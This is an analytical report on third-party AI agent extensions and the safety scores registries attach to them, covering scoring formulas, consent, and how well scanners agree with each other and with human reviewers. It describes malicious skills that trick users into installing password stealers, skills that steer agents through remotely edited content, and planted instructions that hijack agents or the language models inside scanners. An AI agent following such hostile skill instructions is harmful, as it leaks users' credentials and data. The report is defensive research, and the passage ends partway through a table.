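# Whether Numeric Safety Scores Help Users Judge Third-Party Agent Extensions

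## What a person decides when installing an agent extension

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. An agent extension is any third-party package that gives an agent new abilities. People find extensions in registries, which are public catalogues such as ClawHub and skills.sh. Both publish results from scanners, which are programs that inspect extensions and report signs of danger. A safety score combines several of these findings into one number or grade. Whether a score helps depends on what the person looking at it is trying to decide.

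Most extensions take one of three forms. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Its main file is SKILL.md. Anthropic introduced skills in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A plugin is a bundle of components. According to Red Hat guidance from August 2026, a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code can include skills, scripts, commands, settings for MCP servers, and hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically at the start of every session.

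### One installation, step by step

Suppose a person wants a summary of each morning's email and finds a skill for it on skills.sh. They can install it with one command, shown near the top of the registry's front page, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*. The command downloads a folder from a stranger's code repository. The folder contains a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a few lines of metadata (a name, a description, perhaps a list of permissions) and then gives instructions in ordinary English: fetch the unread messages, group them by sender, list the ones that need a reply. The folder may also contain a script that fetches the messages, and that script may install more software from other catalogues. Nesbitt notes in an analysis of skill registries that one skill can trigger several such installs because of a file the user never read.

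The agent loads a skill in stages, which *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as progressive disclosure. It loads the metadata first, the full instructions when a task seems to match, and the scripts only when it needs to run them. According to Nesbitt, most loaders (the part of the agent software that handles skills) put the description of every installed skill into the model's prompt on every turn. A stranger's text therefore reaches the model even if the person installed the skill once and forgot about it. When the skill activates, the whole of SKILL.md joins the agent's instructions and can change what the agent does next, including with tools that aren't part of the skill.

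A skill that summarises email only needs to read the mail, but it inherits all of the agent's access to files, accounts, commands and network connections. If the person has approved shell commands, file editing and network access for the session, every installed skill has all three. The mailbox connection may also allow more than the task requires. Hawkins reported in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (2026) that by September 2026 Claude could send and reply to messages in Gmail. An agent with that ability keeps it while following a skill that only needs to read.

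Nesbitt found that some loaders enforce the list of allowed tools in a skill's metadata, others treat it as advice, and others ignore it. Some count the listed tools as approved in advance while the skill is active, which lets the publisher remove prompts the person would otherwise see. The format leaves room for these differences. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification tiny and "quite heavily under-specified".

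A skill can also change after it is installed. Many loaders update skills automatically at the next launch, usually without asking for approval again when the new version needs access to something new, such as the key to a cloud account. Some changes don't require an update. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a skill called money-radar that gave advice on financial products. On every use, the agent first had to fetch a list of about 60 products, with referral links, from a web address the publisher controlled. By editing that list, the publisher could change what the agent recommended to people who had already installed the skill, and a scan of the original folder would not cover the edit.

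### Who runs the registries

Anthropic created the skill format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. On 22 October 2026, it donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2026). The foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the format. The donation consisted of the standard, its name and logo, code repositories and website. The registries stay with their own operators. Vercel runs skills.sh, and the OpenClaw project runs ClawHub for users of its agent, which works on a person's own computer. In October 2026, security guidance for people who write and install skills was an item on a proposed roadmap.

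There are more agent extensions than anyone is going to read through by hand, even though the published counts are imprecise. Anthropic's announcement reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations, while the counter on skills.sh stands at 1,522,971 skills. Such counts can include copies and dead links. When Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two other registries in December 2025, 7,353 pointed to deleted repositories, and 31,132 remained after the team also removed duplicates, near-empty files and skills in languages other than English. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers at the end of 2025.

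### Is it malicious?

The person installing the email skill faces three questions that are easy to confuse. The most obvious is whether the publisher means harm, and the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 showed that some do. The security company Koi audited every skill then on ClawHub and found 335 malicious ones that used nearly identical tactics. They posed as tools such as wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers, and 17 offered to connect an agent to Gmail and other Google office tools. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section containing instructions to download a program or paste a command into a terminal. Following those instructions installed malware, which on Macs was a known password stealer that also takes browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents.

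A malicious skill's folder could look clean. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a supposed Yahoo Finance tool that no antivirus engine flagged, because it contained almost no code and the harm lay in the steps it asked people to follow. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same trick, a fake prerequisite, in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Publishing a skill was also easy. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), it took only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

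The best-sourced count of malicious skills is in Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which names each one. It reports 341 out of 2,857 skills, or 12 percent. By 16 February the count had risen to 824, in a registry that had grown past 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites at least 1,184 by 5 February, while a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries, summarised in *SKILLLITE* (2026), confirmed only 157 as malicious. All of these figures count listings and do not measure how many people lost passwords or money.

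### How much damage could it do if it were honest?

A skill can be dangerous even when its publisher is honest. VirusTotal distinguished intentionally malicious skills from a large group that were merely careless, with passwords written into the code, unsafe handling of commands or more permissions than the job required. Liu and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of the skills they analysed, and high-severity patterns, which they take as strong signs of malicious intent, in 5.2 percent. They add that their method cannot reliably distinguish between malicious code, negligent code and patterns that are simply risky. A person who takes "vulnerable" to mean "malicious" will therefore often misjudge the publisher.

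Two listings illustrate this second kind of danger. In April 2026 the security company Snyk (2026) gave a skill on skills.sh named clawhub a "Warn" at medium risk. The skill is meant to let an agent fetch and install other skills from ClawHub, and Snyk flagged it for doing this, because it brings in content from strangers, from an address that can influence the agent. The other listing is ClawHub's *RADAAR*, a plugin for managing social media accounts. One API key, a password for software, gives access to 94 tools, which range from reading statistics to publishing posts and sending messages from an inbox. Nothing in the listing suggests bad faith, but if an intruder took over the vendor's server, or the agent misread a request, unwanted posts or messages could go out under the customer's name.

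How much damage an extension can do also depends on the computer it is installed on. The email skill can do little in an agent limited to one folder and a read-only mailbox, but a great deal in one that has credentials for a company's servers. A registry's scanner examines the package, not the computer, so it can at most describe the access an extension asks for or could use.

### Is that authority worth it to this person?

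Whether it makes sense to install an extension varies from person to person, even when the extension and the computer are the same. Let *B* be the extension's value to someone, *L* what that person would lose if it went wrong, and *p* the chance that it does. As a rough rule, installing makes sense when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, or when *p* is below *B*/*L*.

Suppose a student values a year of email summaries at $50 and would lose about $1,000 if the mailbox leaked. The student can accept any risk of a leak below 5 percent. A lawyer who also values the summaries at $50 but would lose $100,000 if clients' confidences leaked should refuse any risk above 0.05 percent. If a scanner could establish with certainty that the risk is 1 percent, the student should install the skill but the lawyer should not, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of them.

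No scan can settle this, because two of the three quantities, *B* and *L*, are not in the file. *B* depends on how much mail the person gets and on whether their mail program already writes summaries. *L* depends on what is in the mailbox, and part of it falls on the people who wrote the messages, who were not asked. A registry could question its users and adjust the score to their answers, which might well be an improvement, but the missing information would still come from the user.

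### When agreement counts as consent

If the person has to answer the last question, they need to know what they are agreeing to. Liu and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers built a skill, presented as a GIF maker, that could silently download and run ransomware.

The idea of meaningful consent comes largely from medicine. In a standard account, Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a patient must have relevant information, understand it, and agree without being under someone else's control. European data protection law adds that consent must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent to an agent extension therefore has five conditions: disclosure, understanding, a real choice, a specific scope and the ability to withdraw.

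Disclosure is the easiest condition to meet in theory, since anyone can open a skill's folder and read it. Understanding is much harder. Red Hat observes that a thorough 200-line skill with three lines that leak data still "reads as a good skill file". A real choice would let the person get the summaries without letting the skill send mail, or switch to a comparable skill that asks for less. A person must also make that choice, and Nesbitt points out that some agents can search a registry and install from it on their own.

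The usual installation falls shortest on scope. A skill can call a command that runs a script that contacts a remote server, and the user has not agreed to any of these steps individually. As Red Hat puts it, "They consented to an install." Withdrawing consent can also fail. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills on ClawHub that set up scheduled tasks, which kept the attackers connected after the skill was removed. Deleting a skill also does not recover a password it has already sent out.

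The main criticism of consent by notice is that better notices would not fix it, as the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argued that people seldom read notices, and misjudge the risks when they do. Even a careful, well-informed person would face too many organisations to deal with one by one, could not foresee how separate pieces of data would later be combined, and would have to weigh an immediate benefit against a vague, distant harm. Solove wanted to keep consent but thought it also needed substantive rules.

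Much of this also applies to extensions. There are many of them, they act in combination, and their publishers can change them. But people look for an extension because they want it, whereas data collection mostly happens in the background of something else, so someone installing an extension is paying attention for at least a moment. A safety score is meant to use that moment, since it takes only a second to read. That helps with Solove's complaint that people do not read notices, but it does not narrow what they are agreeing to.

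### Changing choices and improving them

A safety score that people notice will probably change what they install, but that doesn't show that the score helps them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sets out a more demanding standard, called appropriate reliance. For a safety score, this means following the score when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Another invented case shows that a score can change many decisions while improving few of them. A thousand people are each considering one extension. Ten of the extensions are malicious, and the other 990 are worth having. With no score on the page, 60 percent of people install the extension whether it is good or bad, which makes 6 bad installations and 594 good ones. An alarming score then lowers the rate to 40 percent for both kinds, leaving 4 bad installations and 396 good ones. Of the 200 people whose decisions changed, 2 are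 better off and 198 have gone without something useful.

A more discriminating score might leave 1 bad installation and 584 good ones. It would change only 15 decisions, with five people avoiding a harmful extension and ten others rejecting a useful one. In an experiment that recorded only how many people decided not to install, the alarming score would look far better. To tell the two scores apart, a study has to include both sound and harmful extensions and count the mistakes people make with each. Even that study would count the lawyer's refusal of a sound extension as a mistake, although it was the right decision for the lawyer.

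## How a safety score is calculated

To calculate a safety score, most scanners collect an extension's files, look for signs of danger, weight each finding by its severity, add up the weights and convert the total into a grade. The details vary so much between scanners that the same number can mean opposite things. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner for skills, is the easiest to follow from start to finish because it has published patterns, weights and cut-offs.

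### From files to findings

SkillSpector accepts a code repository, a zip file, a folder or a single SKILL.md, and reads every file in it. It checks the files against 68 patterns in 17 categories, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*. Some patterns are phrases, such as an order never to refuse a request. Others are features of code, such as one line reading a password and another sending it over the network. The scanner also checks a public database for known vulnerabilities in the software a skill relies on. It never runs the skill, and it can't analyse compiled code or text inside images.

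Pattern matching is fast and gives the same result every time, but it ignores a sentence's purpose. agentskill.sh's *agent-skill-trust-check* (2026) is a registry listing for a skill that helps people evaluate other skills before installing them. It shows two security issues, which account for the six points missing from the skill's score of 94 out of 100. One is a medium-severity warning of "potential data exfiltration", meaning the skill might send private data out. The question "Does it send content to remote URLs or webhooks?" in the skill's own safety checklist triggered this warning. The other issue is the skill's own web address.

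agentskill.sh's *Security Dashboard* shows a score of 0 for skills with names such as security-scanner, skillguard, skillvet and permission-creep-scanner. A tool that looks for attacks usually has to contain descriptions of them, so these scores are probably misreadings too, although malware could also use such a name.

A language model can do better here because it can compare what a skill is supposed to do with what its code does. SkillSpector offers this as an optional second stage, which discards false alarms and explains the remaining findings. According to NVIDIA, about 87 percent of the findings that remain are correct. Maple writes in *The Tessl Registry now has security scores, powered by Snyk* that the registry's score comes from an engine that combines models with fixed rules. Maple says it uses models because three lines of plain English in a skill can be enough to make an agent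 steal login keys.

Using a model makes the scanner vulnerable to attack, because the text the model reads may contain instructions aimed at it. NVIDIA includes protections against this in its prompt. The July 2026 version of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* can also report whether the model ran, so that nobody mistakes a low risk score from pattern matching alone for the result of a full scan.

Other tools test a skill by running it. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents SkillTester, which gives an agent the skill and then runs controlled tests, or probes, designed to provoke harmful behaviour. One group of probes checks for unsafe behaviour such as running unfiltered commands, another checks whether the skill accesses files or networks beyond its role, and the last checks whether it leaks passwords or other sensitive data.

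SkillAudit, the system in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), uses a language model to search a skill for 21 risk patterns. An agent then carries out a test task for each risk the model finds. The results depend heavily on the agent. The tests confirmed 23 percent of the risks with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which often refused to comply, and 53 percent with Codex running GPT-5.4. A score from such a test therefore applies to a skill used with one particular agent, and the reader may be using a different one.

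### Weights and totals

SkillSpector adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, then multiplies the total by 1.3 if there are executable scripts. The result is a risk score, so higher numbers mean more danger. The recommendation is "SAFE" for scores up to 20, "CAUTION" from 21 to 50, and "DO NOT INSTALL" above 50.

The email skill can get a poor score even if its publisher is honest. Its script contacts an outside server (medium, 10 points), its metadata has no list of permissions (medium, 10), and it doesn't specify which version of another program it needs (low, 5). These add up to 25 points, which the 1.3 multiplier raises to 32.5, so the recommendation is caution. But the script also has to read an access token to log in to the mailbox, and the scanner counts this as a high-severity pattern worth another 25 points. The total becomes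 50 × 1.3 = 65, and the recommendation changes to not installing the skill. If the language model then discards this finding because a mail tool needs to log in, the recommendation returns to caution.

Adding up findings can also understate a serious problem. Instructions that could cause physical harm count as a critical pattern, even in a skill with no script. A skill with only that finding scores 50 and gets "CAUTION", while a skill with eleven low-severity findings scores 55 and gets "DO NOT INSTALL". NVIDIA's sample report also shows a risk score of 78 for a skill with two high-severity findings in one script, but the published weights give 65.

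SkillAudit starts from 100 and subtracts:

S = max(10, 100 − sum of w × c × e)

Here w is 15 for a high-severity finding, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one. The confidence that the risk exists is c, and the confidence that an agent would trigger it is e, both between 0 and 1. If no test was possible, e is 0.6. Discounting doubtful findings is better than simply counting them all, but the sizes of the penalties are odd. A skill is labeled "Risky" if it scores below 80, and one high-severity finding can lower the score by at most 15 points. A skill with a single fully confirmed way of stealing passwords therefore scores 85 and is not labeled "Risky", while one with five fully confirmed low-severity findings scores 75 and is.

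NVIDIA does not explain how it derived its weights, and it is hard to see how any derivation could be fully objective, since the same fault would harm the student and the lawyer to different degrees. SkillSpector lets users mark findings as accepted, which removes them from later scores. This lets users apply some of their own judgement, but only if they already know enough to judge the findings one by one.

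### Grades and thresholds

Many people will look only at the grade, and some services offer little else. The security company Gen rates skills on skills.sh with four colours. *The trust layer for the agentic era* (Corrons, 2026) announced these ratings without giving a formula.

| Source | Scale | Grades and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| agentskill.sh | 0 to 100, high is safer | Excellent from 90, Good from 70, Medium from 50, Low from 25, Critical below that; a warning under 50 and explicit confirmation under 30 |
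| NVIDIA | 0 to 100, high is more dangerous | Safe to 20, Caution to 50, Do not install above that |
| Wang and colleagues (SkillTester) | 0 to 100, high is safer | Pass at 100, Caution from 80, Risky below that |
| Corrons (Gen on skills.sh) | Four colours | Safe, Low Risk, High Risk, Critical Risk |
| Maple (Snyk on Tessl) | Security score, no formula given | A warning the user can override if there is a high or critical issue |

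A score of 78 is "Good" on agentskill.sh, "Risky" in SkillTester and "DO NOT INSTALL" in SkillSpector. Someone used to one scale will misread another, and scores from different scanners can't be compared without knowing how each was calculated.

Gen bases its colours on an analysis of permissions, behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible malicious intent, so an orange "High Risk" could mean that the publisher seems hostile or that an honest skill has a lot of power. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* separates these cases more clearly, reserving "malicious" for high-confidence proof and using "suspicious" for behaviour that might be harmless, depending on context the scanner doesn't have. ClawHub shows a written overview beside SkillSpector's findings, as on the page for its *Skill Security Scanner*.

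### The case for a single number

One good reason to combine the findings, despite these faults, is speed. The agentskill.sh dashboard lists 335,008 issues across about 107,000 skills, roughly three per skill, and slightly more than half are just calls to outside addresses. Few people would read such lists to choose among a dozen email tools. Wang and colleagues argue for giving users a small number of results they can interpret, with the detailed evidence kept underneath.

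A numeric score also lets a registry sort skills. If one skill mishandles passwords and another can access too many files, the registry can't rank them until somebody decides how much each fault matters. With a formula, that decision is made once and applied to every skill. Tessl shows the security score on each skill's card in the search results, so people can compare skills without opening them. They can also see how an update changed a score, if someone has scanned the new version. Tessl installs the last version that passed a scan, but a user who then runs the update command may get a version that has no security data yet.

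Sorting skills by score is less useful when many have similar scores. On agentskill.sh, 82 percent of skills score 90 or more and only 4 percent fall below the warning threshold. In SkillAudit's test of 226 popular skills, 57 percent scored exactly 100. Users can use scores like these to identify a suspicious minority, but the scores are little help in finding the safest of the remaining skills.

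None of these sources proposes combining safety and usefulness into one score. SkillTester calculates a separate utility score by running the same tasks with and without the skill. A task earns 100 points if the agent succeeds only with the skill, and 0 if it fails with the skill or never uses it. If the agent succeeds both ways, the task earns between 20 and 100, depending on how much time and computation the skill saves. Tessl also separates security from quality and impact. SkillAudit's results support keeping the scores separate, since they show a correlation of only 0.11 between how much skills helped and how safe they were. A useful but dangerous skill could get the same combined score as a safe but mediocre one.

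### What an average hides

SkillTester doesn't weight its security findings at all. Each group of probes gets a pass rate, which is 100 times the number of probes passed divided by the number run. The security score is the average of the three:

S = (s_a + s_p + s_d)/3

The letters stand for abnormal behaviour (a), permission boundary (p) and data protection (d).

Suppose each group has ten probes. One skill passes every probe on behaviour and permissions but only four on data protection, so its group scores are 100, 100 and 40. A second skill passes eight probes in every group and scores 80 in each. Both skills average 80 and get the label "Caution". But the first skill mishandles sensitive data in six of the ten data protection probes, which would rule it out for the lawyer with confidential mail. Someone who only wants to tidy a folder of public documents might reasonably prefer the first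 skill.

SkillTester's reports include the group scores, so a reader can find the 40 there, but not from the label alone. "Caution" requires an average of at least 80, which is possible even if one group scores as low as 40. "Pass" is more informative because it requires an average of 100, and therefore a perfect result in every group.

The average also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. A skill that fails one probe out of 30 gets 96.7, whether it repeated a task too many times or leaked a working password. Each failure in a group of Q probes lowers the score by 100/(3Q), so the same leak would lower it by 6.7 points in a group of five and 1.7 in a group of twenty.

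One alternative is to report the lowest group score. The leaky skill would then get 40 and the other 80, and with the same cut-offs only the leaky one would be "Risky". But this method also loses information. Group scores of 40, 40 and 40 give the same result as 100, 100 and 40, so a publisher who fixed two of three problems would see no improvement.

The worst group score is also more affected by chance than the average. If a sound skill fails any given probe 5 percent of the time by accident, then with ten probes per group, its worst group score will be 80 or lower in about 24 percent of scans, while its average will be that low in only 0.3 percent. A registry that used the worst score would need more probes or a more lenient threshold to avoid alarming people about sound skills. Showing both scores would avoid most of this problem and add only one number.

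### Scoring an app by how unusual it is

Android researchers faced a similar problem more than a decade ago. Android listed an app's permissions before each installation, but most apps requested several, so the warnings all looked alike. *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps* (Peng, Gates and colleagues, 2012) proposed a score that compares each app with the others. People can often choose among several apps that do the same job, and the comparison lets them pick a less risky one. A later journal article, *Generating Summary Risk Scores for Mobile Applications* (Gates, Li and colleagues), developed the idea.

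The score treats an unusual set of permissions as a sign of risk. For each permission, let θ be the share of apps that request it. The probability p of an app's whole set is the product of θ for every permission it requests and 1 − θ for every one it doesn't. The risk score is then

risk score = −ln p

so the less likely the combination, the higher the score. Requesting one more permission adds ln((1 − θ)/θ). In 2011, 2.33 percent of the apps in Google's store asked to read text messages, so that request added 3.74 to an app's score. A permission that 40 percent of apps requested would have added only 0.41. Because raw scores like these mean little to most people, Peng and colleagues suggested converting them into a rank, such as "among the riskiest 1 percent of apps".

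The risk score had to meet three requirements. Removing a permission must always lower the score, malicious apps should generally score high, and the method should be simple enough to understand. The first requirement gives developers a reason to request fewer permissions. The score meets it as long as fewer than half of all apps request each permission. Internet access was the only permission that failed this condition, so leaving it out of the calculation was enough.

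A score based only on rarity ignores how dangerous each permission is, and a malicious developer could lower an app's score by dropping rare permissions that the attack didn't need. Peng and colleagues therefore preferred a version that treats 26 critical permissions as rarer than they are. For the nine most dangerous, it cuts θ to about a third of its original value, so permission to read text messages adds 4.85 to the score instead of 3.74. In tests with 378 malicious apps, a randomly chosen malicious app scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 94 percent of the time. A more complicated model did slightly better, but it gave low scores to some apps with many permissions, which broke the rule that requesting fewer permissions must lower an app's score.

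Rarity is only a proxy for danger. An app that backs up text messages, for example, has a legitimate reason to request an unusual permission. A permission also adds less to the risk score as it becomes more common. Almost every permission became more common among apps between 2011 and 2012, so updating the model could make an unchanged app look safer.

The method would be hard to apply to skills as they now work. Android enforced an app's permission list, but some agents ignore a skill's list, so a publisher could improve the score by leaving permissions off it. SkillSpector addresses this by comparing the list with the code. It reports an undeclared capability as a high-severity finding and a declared but unused permission as a low-severity one.

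### The skill and the request

An extension's files and permissions show what it could do, but the danger in a given use also depends on what it is asked to do. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these capability risk and activation risk. A skill that runs commands may be harmless when it lists the files in a folder, but it becomes dangerous if the agent has just read planted instructions to find passwords and send them to a stranger.

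STARS estimates capability risk from a skill's permissions, wording and source. For activation risk it looks at the request, the sensitivity of the data involved, how far the agent can trust the output of earlier tools, and what has happened in the session so far. It puts both estimates on a common scale and combines them:

R = w × capability risk + (1 − w) × activation risk

An agent could use the result to go ahead, pause for confirmation or block the action.

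Zhang and colleagues tested this on 450 skill calls involving planted instructions, a kind of attack they had left out of the training data. They measured how well each method ranked the most dangerous calls first, with 1 as a perfect result. The combined score reached 0.439, compared with 0.380 for the best method that looked only at the skill. Neither result is strong, since at most 164 of the calls counted as high-risk and a random order would get about 0.36 or less. The gain was smaller on kinds of attack that were in the training data. The researchers also had no independent human ratings of risk, so the target scores came partly from their own formula.

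The distinction matters for registries even if STARS itself needs work, because a registry has no request to examine before installation and can only score capability. The email skill will have the same score whether its user later asks it to summarize newsletters or a client's medical history. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that extensions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together, a risk that individual scores leave out.

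## How well scanners agree with each other and with human reviewers

Several scanners now examine the same skills, and they mostly flag different ones. Some scanners may be wrong, or they may check for different problems. Comparing scanners with each other can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have also compared them with human reviewers.

### Three scanners on ClawHub

ClawHub checks each skill with VirusTotal, SkillSpector and static analysis, which applies fixed rules to find suspicious code and text. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results for 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own tools. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner labeled it suspicious or malicious.

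Slightly more than half of the skills (35,600) were flagged by at least one scanner, and 81.9 percent of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69 percent of the total. SkillSpector flagged 48.7 percent of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.7 percent and static analysis flagged 6.6 percent.

The share of skills on which two scanners agree can be misleading, because two scanners that rarely flag anything will agree on most skills by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

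κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of skills on which the two scanners agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged skills at random, at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills and both passed 32,658, so they agreed on 53.3 percent of skills. By chance alone, they would both flag 3.8 percent (0.077 × 0.487) and both pass 47.3 percent (0.923 × 0.513), so they would agree on 51.1 percent. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.533 − 0.511)/(1 − 0.511), or 0.045. The other two pairs of scanners had kappas of 0.054 and 0.082.

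Agreement is low partly because some scanners flag far more skills than others. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their kappa would have been only 0.16, because SkillSpector flagged so many others. But VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so their kappa could have been above 0.9, and it was 0.054. They had 586 flagged skills in common, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

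### What each scanner looks for

The scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal collects results from about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, so it is good at recognising known malware. It has little evidence to use when a skill's only problem is that its instructions give an agent too much power. Static analysis finds patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. On ClawHub, SkillSpector mainly examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, and how much damage they could do.

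ClawHub's final verdicts show the same division. An automated reviewer, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reads the scanner results and information about a skill's origin and moderation history, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3 percent of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206. No scanner had flagged another 50 of the malicious skills, and the reviewer based those verdicts on the remaining information.

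These verdicts can't establish which scanner was right, since the reviewer had already seen the scanners' results. The reviewer and SkillSpector also both use language models, so they may make the same mistakes. Koc and colleagues therefore call the verdicts "silver-standard" labels and plan to have people check some of the disputed cases.

One skill in the collection, called granola, copies a user's meeting notes to files on their computer, using the desktop app's existing login session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 out of 100, while ClawHub's verdict was clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct. The score reflected what a user would be accepting by letting the skill handle private notes with their own login. The clean verdict meant that the skill was open about this and that its behaviour fitted its purpose.

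A person who took 100 to mean "almost certainly malicious" would reject an honest skill, while someone who saw only the word "clean" might install it without realising that it uses their login. Such cases are common, as SkillSpector had flagged 32.7 percent of the skills with a clean verdict. Its warning about data leaving the computer appeared on 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones. A skill that summarises email can trigger that warning just by delivering the summary to a channel the user chose.

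The size of the score was still informative. SkillSpector's average was 22.1 for clean skills and 59.3 for suspicious ones, although some of this gap may exist because the reviewer took the scanner's findings into account.

### Five scanners on skills.sh

The pattern is similar on skills.sh. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry. Three were Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket, whose results the registry displays. The other two were an open-source scanner from Cisco and the researchers' own analysis using GPT-5.3. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 (72 percent) were flagged by exactly one, and only 33 were flagged by all five.

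The researchers suspected that many flags were false alarms, because a scanner usually examines a skill without the software project it belongs to. They sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged as serious risks, and used a language model to compare each skill with the documentation and code in the surrounding repository. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also independently examined 20 of the repositories. Two repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign.

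Eighteen repositories is a small sample. If 15 percent of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still include no malicious ones about one time in twenty. Holzbauer and colleagues also note that an attacker could build a convincing repository around a harmful skill. They were mainly checking for malice, so a flag on a non-malicious skill with far more access than it needs could still be useful to the person installing it.

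### Scanners against human judgement

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners in June 2026: VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner that uses a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills for which all three gave a usable result. The researchers needed people to read the skills to find out which results were right.

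The researchers kept only skills whose latest version exactly matched a copy archived in March 2026, so that the human reviewers would read the same files as the scanners. This left a pool of 276 skills. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154. The researchers grouped the flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them, and the unflagged ones by how much evidence of powerful access their text contained. They then drew 180 skills at random, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one from every group. In the results, they weighted each skill by the number of skills it represented in the pool.

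Two reviewers labeled all 180 skills separately, without seeing the scanners' results. They were told to flag a skill if it raised a definite concern that called for human review, such as a risk to privacy or money. They were not to flag a skill just because it had access to something sensitive, if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate. After discussing their disagreements, the reviewers flagged 69 skills and passed 111. Their flags mean "needs review", which is much broader than "malicious".

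The language-model scanner had the highest sensitivity, flagging 61.06 percent of the skills that needed review, compared with 25.11 percent for VirusTotal and 21.67 percent for static analysis. Static analysis had the highest specificity, leaving 95.38 percent of sound skills unflagged. The reviewers judged that a weighted 24.16 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed review, so a clean result from all three scanners was weak evidence that a skill did not need review.

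### How well people agree

Human reviewers disagree too. For *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), two of the researchers with experience in computer security independently reviewed 359 skills that their detector had flagged. They classified each as openly malicious, secretly malicious, a security testing tool, or a false alarm. About a third of the skills (121) remained in dispute and did not count towards the detector's accuracy.

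People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) asked three outside analysts to judge 59 specific findings, such as a place in the code where text from a web page could run as a command. They were unanimous on 57, or 97 percent. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, since they eventually confirmed 53 of the 59. Three people who each said yes at random 90 percent of the time would be unanimous on about 73 percent of findings. The analysts had also read the scanner's report, which may have influenced all of them in the same direction.

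The analysts considered the findings much less severe than the scanner's settings implied. The scanner generally rates code execution problems as high or critical, but the analysts rated none of the 12 they confirmed above medium. Of all 53 confirmed findings, they rated 41 low and only one high. With SkillSpector's weights, changing one finding from high to low removes at least 20 points, so reviewers could confirm every finding behind a score and still think the score was far too alarming.

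The labels used to test scanners also conflict sometimes. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections of skills and found 34 cases in which the same text was labeled malicious in one place and benign in another. They left these cases out of their test.

### Why one scanner gets such different results

The measured accuracy of Cisco's scanner depends heavily on the test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran it on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. It caught 73 of the malicious skills (91 percent) but also flagged 33 of the benign ones (55 percent). In *Malicious SkillBench*, which has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills, the same scanner caught only 6.4 percent of the malicious skills and flagged just 0.8 percent of the benign ones.

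Much of the difference comes from the decision rule, which turns a list of findings into a yes or no. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised any alert, a rule they had chosen using a separate set of 560 skills. Wang and colleagues counted only findings that the scanner rated high or critical.

*SkillGate* (2026) isolates the effect of the severity threshold by applying several thresholds to the same 150 malicious and 1,500 benign skills. When any finding counted, Cisco's scanner flagged 82 percent of the malicious skills and 86 percent of the benign ones, slightly worse than guessing. When only high and critical findings counted, it flagged 6.7 percent of the malicious skills and 1.3 percent of the benign ones.

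| Test | What counts as a flag | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
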